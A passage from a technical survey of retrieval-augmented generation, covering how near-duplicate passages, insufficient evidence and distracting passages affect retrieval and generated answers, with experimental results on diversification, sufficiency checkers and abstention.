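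MMR reduced coverage of the needed articles on the original pools, which had almost no near-duplicates. Plain similarity ranking covered 78.7%, compared with 78.0% for MMR at $\lambda = 0.9$, 72.8% at 0.7 and 48.1% at 0.3. The sets became more varied even as coverage fell, with the Vendi score rising from 3.08 under plain ranking to 4.00 at the strongest MMR setting. On ArguAna, where the task is to find the counter-argument to a given argument, MMR at 0.5 cut the ranking score nDCG from 38.3 to 0.2 on a scale of 100. The counter-argument lies right next to the question in the embedding space, and MMR pushed it down the ranking.

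Better tuning would not have gained much on these pools. Even choosing the best method and setting for each question, with the right articles already known, would have improved on plain ranking for only 5.8% of the questions. Crowding like that in the Birthday Honours case therefore seems rare in HotpotQA, or at least these methods can rarely fix it.

The team then added near-copies, made by shuffling the sentences of existing passages, while keeping the pool size constant. To measure repetition, they calculated the share of passage pairs in the pool with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

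| Near-duplicate pairs | Plain ranking | Always MMR (λ = 0.7) | Decision rule | Questions where the rule used MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 0.7% |
| 0.12% | 76.7 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 15.5% |
| 0.30% | 71.1 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 81.0% |
| 1.2% | 54.5 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 90.0% |
| 14.7% | 52.6 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 92.9% |

MMR overtook plain ranking when somewhere between 0.12% and 0.30% of passage pairs were near-duplicates. In a pool of 100 passages, which has 4,950 pairs, that is about 6 to 15 pairs, which is easy to overlook. The exact level depends on the set-up. Half of the added copies were of passages the question needed, which is a deliberately harsh test because copies of one needed article crowd out the other.

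Overlapping passages are a more natural test, and the effect was smaller with them. When 60-word passages overlapped by three quarters, plain ranking covered 75.0% on HotpotQA and MMR covered 76.6%. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four passages, plain ranking covered 73.2% and MMR 85.0%. These figures may be too high, because the team gave credit for any piece of a needed passage, even one that lacked the answer.

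On SciFact, however, where most questions have a single relevant document, MMR did not differ significantly from plain ranking at any level of added copies. When a question needs only one piece of evidence, extra copies of the right passage waste space but don't remove the answer.

The decision rule in the table combines these findings. It computes the Vendi score of the plain top five and switches to MMR only if the score is below the number of evidence pieces the question needs, which is two for HotpotQA. When the team tuned the threshold instead of fixing it, tuning gave 1.83, and values from 1.5 to 2.5 worked about as well. For questions that need one piece, the rule never switches, because the Vendi score can't fall below 1.

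The rule also improved the answers on the most repetitive pools. With passages chosen by plain ranking, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model gave exactly the reference answer for 50.8% of the questions on the original pools and 41.7% on the most repetitive ones. With the rule, it did so for 50.8% and 47.8%.

A deployed system would have to estimate how many pieces of evidence each question needs. Brouillette and colleagues took that number from the datasets' labels and did not test the rule with estimates. The rule is probably also weak on questions that compare near-identical documents. If someone asks how a supplier's delays changed between two years and the top five passages are all sibling tables, their Vendi score of about 1.5 would trigger MMR, which might then drop one of the two tables the question needs.

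### Why earlier studies disagreed

Some earlier studies found that diversifying the retrieved passages improved answers, while others found that it made no difference or did harm. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for diversifying in *AdaGReS*, on the grounds that near-copies waste the limited space in the prompt. They score each set of passages as a whole, taking its total similarity to the question and subtracting a penalty for every similar pair. The penalty adapts to the candidate passages and the space available. They report better answers on Natural Questions and on a repetitive collection of drug information.

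On the other side, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested hundreds of RAG configurations on a mixed collection built from standard benchmarks. Switching MMR off was one of the three changes that improved retrieval most when measured separately. (Together the three gained 17%, much less than the 47% that adding up their separate gains would predict. Levy and colleagues think this is partly because reranking already does some of what dropping MMR does.)

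Brouillette and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how much repetition the pools contained. Studies that favoured diversity often cut long documents into pieces or fetched overlapping text several times, while those that found no benefit used collections with few copies. Their own results fit this explanation, reproducing both findings with the same questions and methods. It is less certain that repetition explains the differences between the earlier papers, because those papers also used different encoders and different numbers of extra language-model calls. The gain that Peng and colleagues report on Natural Questions is also harder to explain this way, since the answers in that dataset come from Wikipedia, where Cho and Lee found little repetition.

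### What copies do when nothing contradicts them

Copies could affect the generator even if they don't displace anything the answer needs. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about invented events, which no generator could answer from its training. They gave four generators up to five documents, which were either exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or documents from different genres, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry. They had checked that GPT-4o, a stronger model, could answer the question from each original document alone.

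The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives results when the generator received only an encyclopedia entry. These results come from a separate part of the study, which used a somewhat different set of questions.

| Generator | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres | One encyclopedia entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
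| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 | 84.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 | 82.4 |

Two to five copies or paraphrases mostly did not change correctness significantly compared with the single original. The exceptions were small. The smallest model gained three to four percentage points from paraphrases and from two or three copies, the 3-billion-parameter model lost about three points with five copies, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost two to three points with two or three paraphrases. Documents from five genres, by contrast, raised correctness by 12 to 25 percentage points over five copies, a relative increase of 17% to 47%.

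Ross and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the variety of genres and not from better information. They repeated the test on 252 questions for which no document contained the wording of the answer, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score still rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five genres. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that one of the added documents happened to contain the exact answer.

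But the last column suggests that variety may help largely because it makes the set more likely to include one document that states the fact clearly. Generators did much better with encyclopedia entries than with social media posts, from which they answered only 53% of the questions correctly on average. A set with all five genres always includes an encyclopedia entry, whereas five copies of a social media post do not. For three of the four models, the encyclopedia entry alone accounts for most of the gain, and Gemma did slightly better with it than with all five genres.

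Either way, these results don't justify using MMR for every search. The researchers built the varied sets only from documents that supported the answer. MMR doesn't check for support, and when a pool contains few copies, it often replaces a useful passage with one that is merely different.

### Repetition mistaken for agreement

Copies matter more when the retrieved passages disagree with one another or with what the generator learned in training. Three independent sources reporting the same figure provide some evidence for it, but three copies of one report are no better than one. A generator may still give the copies more weight.

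*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and about 15,000 passages from the web. In one test, four models received up to ten passages that all opposed their initial answer. The passages were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one. All four models changed their answers more often with paraphrases (70% to 77% of questions, depending on the model) than with distinct passages (63% to 68%).

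For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, distinct passages worked better than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases worked better as the number grew. Repetition had less effect on that model when the prompt already contained a passage for each side, though this was not true of some smaller models. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so they may have been clearer than the original web text, which could explain part of their advantage. Changing an answer to a disputed question also isn't necessarily a mistake.

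Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used stricter controls. They showed 13 models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or thing, with one table attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user. Most models favoured the agency. The team then gave the social media claim more apparent support in three ways and measured how far the models' preference moved:

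| How the social media claim appears | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Table shown twice, with the same user both times | 30.0 points |
| Table shown twice, with a different user each time | 33.9 points |
| Table shown once, with two users named above it | 6.2 points |

Showing the table twice made all 13 models prefer the social media claim, even when both copies came from the same user. Adding a second user made little difference unless the table appeared again. So the models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

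Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning a small Gemma model and giving it a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The models had to choose between two options without reasoning first, so repetition may have a weaker effect on a current model that compares its sources before answering.

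These results are consistent with those of Ross and colleagues, whose documents never disagreed. Extra copies have little effect when all the evidence agrees, but they can change which claim the generator accepts when the evidence conflicts. This is a risk in archives that keep old versions. If last year's travel policy is in three handbooks and this year's is in one, a search may return three passages with the old limit and one with the new, and the generator may give the old limit because it appears more often.

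### Checking the retrieved sets

The first step is to remove passages that are identical character for character, which software can do with little computation before anyone asks a question. The software should record where each copy came from, since it may matter later that two departments use the same policy.

One can compute the share of near-duplicate pairs among the top 100 passages for a sample of real questions, along with the Vendi score of the set that goes to the generator. The levels in the HotpotQA experiment are only a rough guide, because a cosine of 0.95 indicates different degrees of similarity in different encoders. With a smaller encoder, MMR began to help at a share somewhere between 0.01% and 0.06%. Reading the sets with the lowest Vendi scores by hand can show whether they contain copies or similar passages that differ in a year, a name or a figure.

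You can test whether copies are crowding out evidence by keeping one passage from each group of copies and filling the free places with the next passages in the ranking. If a needed passage now appears, repetition was part of the problem. Otherwise, the retriever ranked the evidence too low for other reasons, and the earlier tests are more likely to reveal why.

To test whether repetition affects the answer directly, one can remove the copies without replacing them and give the generator the same question in a separate run. The prompt still contains the same facts, so if the answer changes, the cause is probably the lack of repetition or the shorter prompt. Running the original prompt several times shows how much the answer varies by chance.

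## Checking whether the passages are enough to answer

Removing duplicate passages frees space in the prompt, but the passages that fill it may still lack something the answer needs. The whole set must be compared with the question, because even accurate scores for individual passages can't show whether they are enough together.

The *Parasite* question shows why. The director passage and the birth passage together are sufficient. If the director passage scores at least as high as the birth passage, replacing the birth passage with a second copy of the director passage lowers no score, but the set no longer contains a birth year. If the birth passage scores higher, replacing the director passage with a second copy of the birth passage also lowers no score, but the set no longer identifies the film's director. Any rule that favours sets with higher passage scores, whether it adds the scores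 or takes the highest, therefore rates some insufficient set at least as highly as the sufficient one. Penalizing copies doesn't solve this, because the award passage is not a copy and also lacks the birth year.

### Needed passages that don't resemble the question

The birth passage never mentions the film, so it probably resembles the question less than the useless award passage does. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (Song and Lee, 2026) measures the extent of this problem for a question by dividing the number of passages it needs by the number that connect to it directly. The ratio for the *Parasite* question is 2, because it needs two passages and only the director passage connects to it directly.

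The system uses a model that scores whole sets of passages. The model was trained to rank a complete set above the same set with a useless passage added, and to rank both above any set missing a needed passage. Scoring every possible set isn't feasible, since 30 candidate passages form more than a billion sets. Instead, the system starts with single passages, keeps the most promising sets, and adds one passage at a time, rescoring the whole set after each addition.

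Across three collections of multi-step questions and two first-stage retrievers, a generator's answers matched the reference exactly 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points more often with these sets than with the five passages that a cross-encoder ranked highest. The sets averaged only 3.5 passages. The gain tended to be larger when less of the evidence connected directly to the question. But the system picks the best set it can find, which is still insufficient if the candidates don't include the birth passage.

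### Passages cut off from their context

A set of passages can also fall short because of how the software split the documents. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) gives the example "He became emperor in 1804", from a document that names Napoleon only in earlier paragraphs. Anthropic gives the example "the company's revenue grew by 3%", from a passage that doesn't name the company or the quarter. Such passages are hard to find, and they don't establish the answer even when the retriever returns them.

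The Napoleon example comes from a study that built tests to measure the effect on retrieval. One test uses a single insurance document split into 60 passages, with questions that are ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know the document's structure. An ordinary encoder scored 12.4 out of 100 on the ranking measure nDCG, and 100 after a language model added a description of the context to each passage. The score rose from 19.1 to 53.9 on football articles rewritten so that only the first passage names the subject. On COVID-QA, whose questions often share technical terms with the right passage, it fell from 61.7 to 60.7. The first two tests create the problem on purpose, so they show how severe it can be but don't measure how common it is.

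Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, found much smaller effects on Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. They put the title and section headings in front of each passage, and compared this with adding headings from other documents, since any added text changes an embedding. On a score from 0 to 1, the real headings did better by 0.010 on Wikipedia and 0.016 on the papers. Cutting documents at section boundaries instead of at a fixed length helped two to four times as much as adding the headings. Missing context probably affects very short passages more. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) attributes the poor results of single-statement passages to lost context.

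Splitting a document can remove necessary context without making the passage look incomplete. The revenue passage is obviously incomplete, but "Staff may claim up to €150 a night" looks like a full answer even if the heading it lost was "Rates for 2019". Judging a sample of passages twice, first as the generator receives them and then with their headings and neighbouring text, can reveal these gaps. If the judgement changes, the splitting is at fault. The first judgement must use only the retrieved text, because a person with the whole document open will supply the missing company or year without noticing.

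### The sufficient-context test

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a test that needs no reference answer. It defines a context as sufficient if the information in it gives a plausible answer to the question, meaning an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace.

The reader may combine facts but may not invent the connection between them. If the context says only that Bob's mother was born in New York, it doesn't establish where Bob was born. It does if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context is sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Inconclusive or contradictory information counts as insufficient.

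A sufficient context can still be wrong. If the search returns only last year's travel policy, the passages are sufficient to answer with the old limit. Adding this year's policy could even make the context insufficient if nothing in the text shows which limit is in force.

To apply the definition automatically, Joren's team used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The prompt has it list the questions that lead to a verdict, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, answer them one by one, and only then decide. The researchers compared its verdicts with their own labels for 115 difficult cases:

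| Method | Needs a reference answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example | no | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter rating model | no | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | no | 87.0% |
| Entailment model with 11 billion parameters | yes | 82.6% |
| Checking whether the answer string appears | yes | 80.9% |

With so few cases, the 93% is uncertain by about five points either way. FLAMe accepts only a limited amount of text, so the team split the context into pieces of up to 1,600 tokens and labeled it sufficient if any one piece was. If the director passage and the birth passage are in different pieces, this method can't detect that they are sufficient together.

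The reliability of a "sufficient" verdict also depends on how often the retriever finds sufficient passages. Gemini's eight errors were split evenly between accepting insufficient contexts and rejecting sufficient ones, so it wrongly accepted about 4 of the 50-odd insufficient contexts. If the retrieved passages were sufficient for only 200 of 1,000 questions, Gemini would, at the same error rates, accept about 187 of those 200 and about 60 of the other 800. Roughly a quarter of its "sufficient" verdicts would then be wrong.

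The rater also labelled 55.4% of a MuSiQue sample insufficient, although the dataset supplies passages meant to support the answers. Either many of those passages leave gaps or the rater is too strict. In both cases, a dataset's own labels don't guarantee sufficiency under this definition.

### Making the test hard to cheat

A test of a sufficiency checker needs sets that are sufficient and sets that aren't, and any other difference between them gives the checker a shortcut. Chen and colleagues examined this problem in the study that the *Parasite* example comes from. They used pairs of three types:

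- deletion, which removes a needed passage, such as the birth passage
- substitution, which replaces it with another, such as the award passage
- question swap, which keeps both passages but asks where the director was born

The metric is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the sufficient side gets the higher score. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

Simple clues can score very well on this measure. On SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions added, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable question in each pair was not about the passage. The same count scored 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the passage. On IIRC, a collection of questions about incomplete articles, the number of passages alone scored 0.891.

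Substitution keeps the number of passages fixed, but the wording can reveal the swap. For HotpotQA, the substitutes came from other questions' passages. A typical substitute contained 4.6% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, compared with 44.8% for the passage it replaced. This is the reverse of the *Parasite* case, where the needed passage has little in common with the question. A rule based only on the lowest overlap between any passage and the question scored 0.941, so a high score on these pairs is weak evidence that a checker can find gaps of the *Parasite* type.

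### Three signals combined

The team's own checker, RINSE, runs before the generator and adds up three signals. They correspond to a part of the question that the passages don't cover, passages that are on the subject but don't answer the question, and evidence spread over several passages.

For the coverage signal, RINSE splits the question into overlapping stretches of four word pieces and finds the best match for each stretch across the passages, using both shared words and a small reranker. For the answer signal, a model trained to mark answers in text compares its best candidate with the option "no answer". For the third signal, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters processes the question and up to five passages together without generating text. RINSE takes the model's internal state at the last word piece and measures how far it lies along the direction that separated sufficient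 from insufficient sets of passages in training.

The final score for a question $q$ and a set $E$ is

$$s(q,E) = \sum_{r} \frac{h_r(q,E) - c_r(|E|) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $h_r$ is the raw value of signal $r$. Larger sets offer more chances of a match, so $c_r(|E|)$ subtracts the value expected for a set of that size. The mean $\mu_r$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ put the three signals on one scale, and all three have equal weight. For each evaluation dataset, the team fitted these values without using that dataset.

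The next table compares RINSE with Self-RAG, which was the best of ten earlier methods, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which was given the 2024 rater's instructions. Self-RAG scores each passage separately and keeps the highest score.

| Dataset | Type of pair | RINSE | Self-RAG | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | question swap | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.799 |
| New Wikipedia articles | question swap | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.864 |
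| HotpotQA | substitution | 0.853 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| MuSiQue | substitution | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.788 |
| NeoQA (invented news) | deletion | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
| IIRC | different questions and passages | 0.926 | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| Average | | 0.837 | 0.746 | 0.784 |

RINSE has the best average and takes 36.5 milliseconds for a typical question on one GPU. Its advantage over GPT-6 Luna is less clear than it looks, because that model gave only yes-or-no labels. It gave both sides of a pair the same label in 26% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset, and each tie counted as half correct. These figures imply that when the two labels differed, the model ordered the pair correctly at least 88% of the time on average. A graded score has an advantage on this measure that it may not have when a system only needs a yes-or-no decision.

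RINSE does worst on SQuAD 2.0, where the unanswerable questions reuse the passage's vocabulary. Its coverage signal scores only 0.579 there, and the language-model signal alone (0.712) scores higher than the sum of the signals. On NeoQA, the answer signal fails, scoring 0.508, because the articles still contain plausible answers after the needed one is removed.

Some of RINSE's lead shrinks when the clues are controlled. On IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, it scores 0.773, about the same as GPT-6 Luna. On HotpotQA pairs that tie on the least-overlap clue, it scores 0.776. Adding the same 20 unrelated passages to both sides lowers its average from 0.847 to 0.804. (The starting value differs from the table because this experiment puts the passages in a different order.)

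The most relevant test for a working system uses passages that retrievers returned. It compares the top five passages from BM25 with the top five from a dense retriever, in the 3,149 cases where only one set contained all the annotated evidence. RINSE picked the complete set with an average accuracy of 0.813, compared with 0.800 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.674 for Self-RAG. This shows that RINSE doesn't depend on artificial edits, but the test excludes questions for which neither retriever found all the evidence, which are often the ones a check most needs to catch.

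### Why a cut-off on similarity is a poor substitute

Many systems have no such checker and just discard passages below a minimum similarity score. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, tested how well this works with 11 retrievers on 28 datasets. They counted a search as successful if the top 25 results included at least one relevant document. They then calculated AUROC, which here measures how often a successful search had a higher top score than a failed one. Chance is again 0.5.

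On four ordinary search collections, the best retriever reached 0.754. On BRIGHT, whose questions require more reasoning, every retriever fell between 0.520 and 0.611, so the top score barely predicted success. The difference between the highest score and the 25th predicted it better, at roughly 0.60 to 0.65. When a generator answered only the tenth of BRIGHT questions with the highest top scores, it got 65.8% right, barely more than its 63.5% overall. Choosing the tenth with the largest score differences instead raised accuracy to 74.1%.

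According to Holdcroft and colleagues, when a search succeeds, one relevant document often stands out from the rest, while a failed search tends to return many with similar scores. Checking for this difference seems less likely to work in an archive full of near-identical documents, where the right passage doesn't stand out either. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) adds signals for multi-step questions, such as the question's length and the best score from a second search. But a search can count as a success in the BRIGHT study without returning enough to answer the question. For the *Parasite* question, a search that returned only the director passage would count as a success.

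Calibration turns a similarity score into an estimated success rate, so that about 80% of cases with a score of 0.8 turn out well. Raw cosine scores needn't have this property. The usual method is to fit a rising curve from scores to observed success rates. This keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't improve an AUROC of 0.54. If 60% of searches succeed and the top score carries no information, the calibrated score will at best be 0.6 for every question. Fitting a separate curve for each type of question can help if similar scores correspond to different success rates for each type, because the question type adds information that the raw score lacks.

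Ranking passages by their estimated probability of relevance works better than ranking by similarity, but it doesn't show whether the passages together are enough to answer. Tatar and Şener had two commercial models estimate, for each document separately, the probability that it bears on a scientific claim. Reordering the top 50 results by these estimates raised nDCG from 0.641 to 0.754 with one model and 0.780 with the other. They didn't test whether the probabilities were calibrated. Even with perfect estimates, two copies of the director passage could both correctly score 0.9, although the second adds no information.

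Calibrating a score for the whole set makes more sense. This requires a sample of real questions whose retrieved passages people have labelled sufficient or insufficient, and a new sample whenever the retriever or documents change. High pairwise accuracy isn't enough to set a cut-off. For example, the sufficient and insufficient sets might score 0.9 and 0.8 for one question and 0.3 and 0.2 for another. Both pairs are in the right order, but no single cut-off separates the sufficient sets from the insufficient ones. When Chen and colleagues used RINSE with a fixed cut-off in front of 12 generators, the share of insufficient sets that led to an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient sets that led to an answer also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

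### Deciding whether to answer

A written list of requirements is slower than a score, but it shows what is missing. A person can use the following procedure on a sample of failures, and a language model can follow it for every question:

1. Before reading the passages, list every fact the answer needs, along with any date, unit, condition or calculation. For the *Parasite* question, the list is "who directed the film" and "when that person was born".
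2. For each item, mark the exact words in a passage that supply it. The words must make clear which person, company or period they refer to, or the item remains open.
3. Check the connections between items. The director and the person in the birth passage have to be the same Bong Joon-ho.
4. If every item has support and no passage contradicts another, answer.
5. If an item is open, search for it separately, using what the passages have already supplied. "When was Bong Joon-ho born?" is a much easier search than the original question.
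6. If the item is still open after a fixed number of searches, abstain and name what is missing.

*Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) gives a prompt for a similar check, which marks each part of the question as covered, partial or missing and writes a new search for each gap. The prompt compares the parts with a finished answer, but you can supply the passages instead. When new results come in, *AdaGATE* (2026) favours passages that fill a remaining gap and penalizes those that resemble passages already chosen.

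Turning the list back into a number can hide a gap. *EvLink* (2026) calculates how well a set $R$ covers a requirement $b$ as

$$\text{cov}(b,R) = 1 - \prod_{d \in R}(1-\phi_{d,b})$$

where $\phi_{d,b}$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly passage $d$ supports the requirement. It then adds up the coverage of all requirements and picks passages that increase the total. That is reasonable for choosing passages, but not for deciding whether they are enough. If a scorer gives the award passage 0.3 for the director's birth date, five copies of it reach $1 - 0.7^5$, or 0.83, without containing any date. A total can also look good when one requirement has plenty of support and another has none. For the decision to answer, the requirement with the weakest support should count, and copies should count once.

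The limit on searches in the last step matters because more text doesn't necessarily make a generator better at declining to answer when it should. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, correct abstention averaged 56.4% after one search and 46.4% with repeated searching.

A system that abstains whenever the passages are insufficient also loses some answers it would have gotten right. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, partly from parametric knowledge and partly by guessing. They therefore combined the rater's rating with the model's confidence, which on some datasets improved accuracy for the same number of questions answered. This suits a system whose users mainly want correct answers. If every answer must be supported by a document, a correct guess is still a failure, and the system should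 abstain or say that the passages don't support the answer.

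## Measuring what weak passages do to the generated answer

A generator can write a fluent answer even when its passages don't contain the information needed. Suppose that for the *Parasite* question it receives only the director passage and the award passage. It may answer "1969" because it learned Bong's birth year in training, which is correct but not supported by the passages. It may also answer "2019", the only year in the text. The user needs it to abstain and explain that the passages contain no date of birth.

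Sometimes the generator has to fill only a small gap from memory. Joren and colleagues give the example of a question about who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The retrieved text names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse but doesn't link the game to the Mickey Mouse series, so the generator has to supply that link from memory. Luck plays a larger part in other correct answers, because some questions allow only "yes" or "no".

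A model can deny a true premise when the retrieved passages don't cover it. *DeclineCraft* tests models with questions about additions to the video game *Minecraft* that are too recent for its search collection. One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B abstained and pointed out the gap. Qwen3 32B denied that copper horse armor exists and gave the 7 points of golden horse armor instead. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no passages in this run, made up a value of 8.

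*Twin Worlds* (2026), which describes a method for abstention, attributes such failures partly to training that aims at high benchmark scores. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, explain how those scores encourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and an abstention earns nothing. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if

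$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With ordinary accuracy, $k$ is 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. If $k$ is 4, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

### How much one passage distracts

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how strongly a passage without the answer tempts a generator to answer anyway. They show the generator one question $q$ and one such passage $p$, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is

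$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{abstain} \mid q, p)$$

If the generator has a 0.9 probability of abstaining, the effect is 0.1. The calculation uses the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the generator doesn't have to write anything.

This measures how readily the generator answers, which is not quite the same as whether the passage misled it. A generator that ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory also gets a high value. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the effect mainly to compare passages for the same question. This precaution mattered for one of their seven models, Falcon-3-3B, which often answered regardless of what the passage contained.

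They collected distracting passages by searching Wikipedia and by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types:

- related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question is about Lincoln's own
- hypothetical, which describes a situation where the answer would be different
- negation, which mentions a wrong answer in order to reject it
- modal statement, which presents a wrong answer as something that may be true

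Among the written types, modal statements distracted most on average and related-topic passages least. A passage apparently distracts more if it contains a plausible answer than if it is only on the right subject. The top retrieved passages often contain one. For example, one question was when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005). The search found a passage about a later dubbed version that aired there in September 2007, and this passage had a distracting effect of 1.0 on all seven models. Llama-3.2-3B answered September 2007 even when the correct passage was also in the prompt.

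Passages without the answer were more distracting the higher they ranked, and reranking with a cross-encoder further raised the average distracting effect in the top positions. Amiraz and colleagues explain that the retriever ranked these passages highly by mistake, and that what misleads a retriever can also mislead a generator. A reranker applies a stricter test, so the passages without the answer that it still ranks highly are likely to resemble an answer more closely.

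The average leaves out the passages with the answer, which a reranker also moves up, so this doesn't mean that reranking makes answers worse overall. Possible filtering errors are another reason for caution. The team removed any passage that contained the reference answer or that an entailment model judged to imply it. If this filter missed some passages that do answer the question, those would probably rank high and lead the generator to answer, so they would look like strong distractors. *DeclineCraft* still gives independent support, because adding query rewriting and reranking to its search made all 12 models tested abstain correctly less often.

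Distracting passages also lower accuracy when the evidence is present. Amiraz and colleagues gave each generator the correct passage from Natural Questions and one other passage. A weak distractor (a distracting effect below 0.2) lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and a hard one (above 0.8) lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5. With a hard distractor, the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the smallest loss, from 81.1% to 75.2%. Mostly the same passages were distracting across models, so a passage that misleads one generator is likely to mislead another.

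### Why passages on the right subject do more harm than random ones

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared three kinds of passage: relevant ones, distracting ones on the same subject, and random ones retrieved for a different question. They called a question easy if the generator could answer it without any passage, and hard otherwise. These are the percentages for Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions:

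| Passage shown | Easy: correct | Easy: wrong | Easy: abstained | Hard: correct | Hard: wrong | Hard: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 65.2 | 27.8 | 7.0 |
| Distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 74.2 |
| Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 98.1 |

The model nearly always abstained when given a random passage, but when given a distracting one, it gave a wrong answer to almost 30% of the questions it could answer correctly on its own.

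Yeh and Li also looked at the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, just before it answers. A random passage moved this state far from where it was with the question alone, and the model tended to abstain when the state moved far. A distracting passage moved it much less. In the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, random passages had little effect on the state, and the model still answered 89.4% of the easy questions correctly.

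These correlations don't prove that the shift causes the abstention, but they suggest that this model has learned to abstain more when the text is off the subject than when it lacks the answer. If so, a similarity search removes the same passages that would have led the generator to abstain, and keeps passages that look relevant whether or not they contain the answer.

### Telling the generator to abstain

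Instructing a generator to abstain does not reliably prevent it from answering when the evidence is insufficient. Chen and colleagues told 12 generators from seven model families to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They used 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 with insufficient evidence, drawn evenly from the six datasets used to test their RINSE scorer. The generators still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and they refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence.

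Either figure alone can mislead, since a generator that refuses everything would never answer without evidence. The difference between the two answer rates shows how much the evidence affects the decision:

| Generator | Answered with sufficient evidence | Answered with insufficient evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 99.7% | 99.3% | 0.4 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 97.0% | 82.7% | 14.3 |
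| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 70.3% | 53.7% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 84.0% | 55.3% | 28.7 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 73.0% | 40.7% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 88.3% | 48.7% | 39.6 |
| Phi-4 | 81.7% | 40.0% | 41.7 |

The largest Qwen3 model was considerably better than the smallest at distinguishing sufficient from insufficient questions. It answered many more of the sufficient ones and only slightly fewer of the insufficient ones, so looking at the insufficient questions alone would understate the benefit of size. None of the 12 models is a frontier model.

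Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, got far better results from three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When none of the five passages contained the answer, models with an instruction to abstain answered at most 1% of the questions. The test was probably easier because Setiawan removed all the evidence, while many of Chen and colleagues' insufficient sets keep part of it, such as the director passage without the birth passage. Setiawan's models also had to mark each reply as "answer" or "abstain" in a separate field, which may have helped.

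The instruction worked much less well against a false passage. Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same kind, and added four passages without the answer. In one case, Anne Archer replaced the singer Tami Lynn. The models answered 41.6% of the questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted one. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first lowered the share of questions they answered only slightly, to 37.8%.

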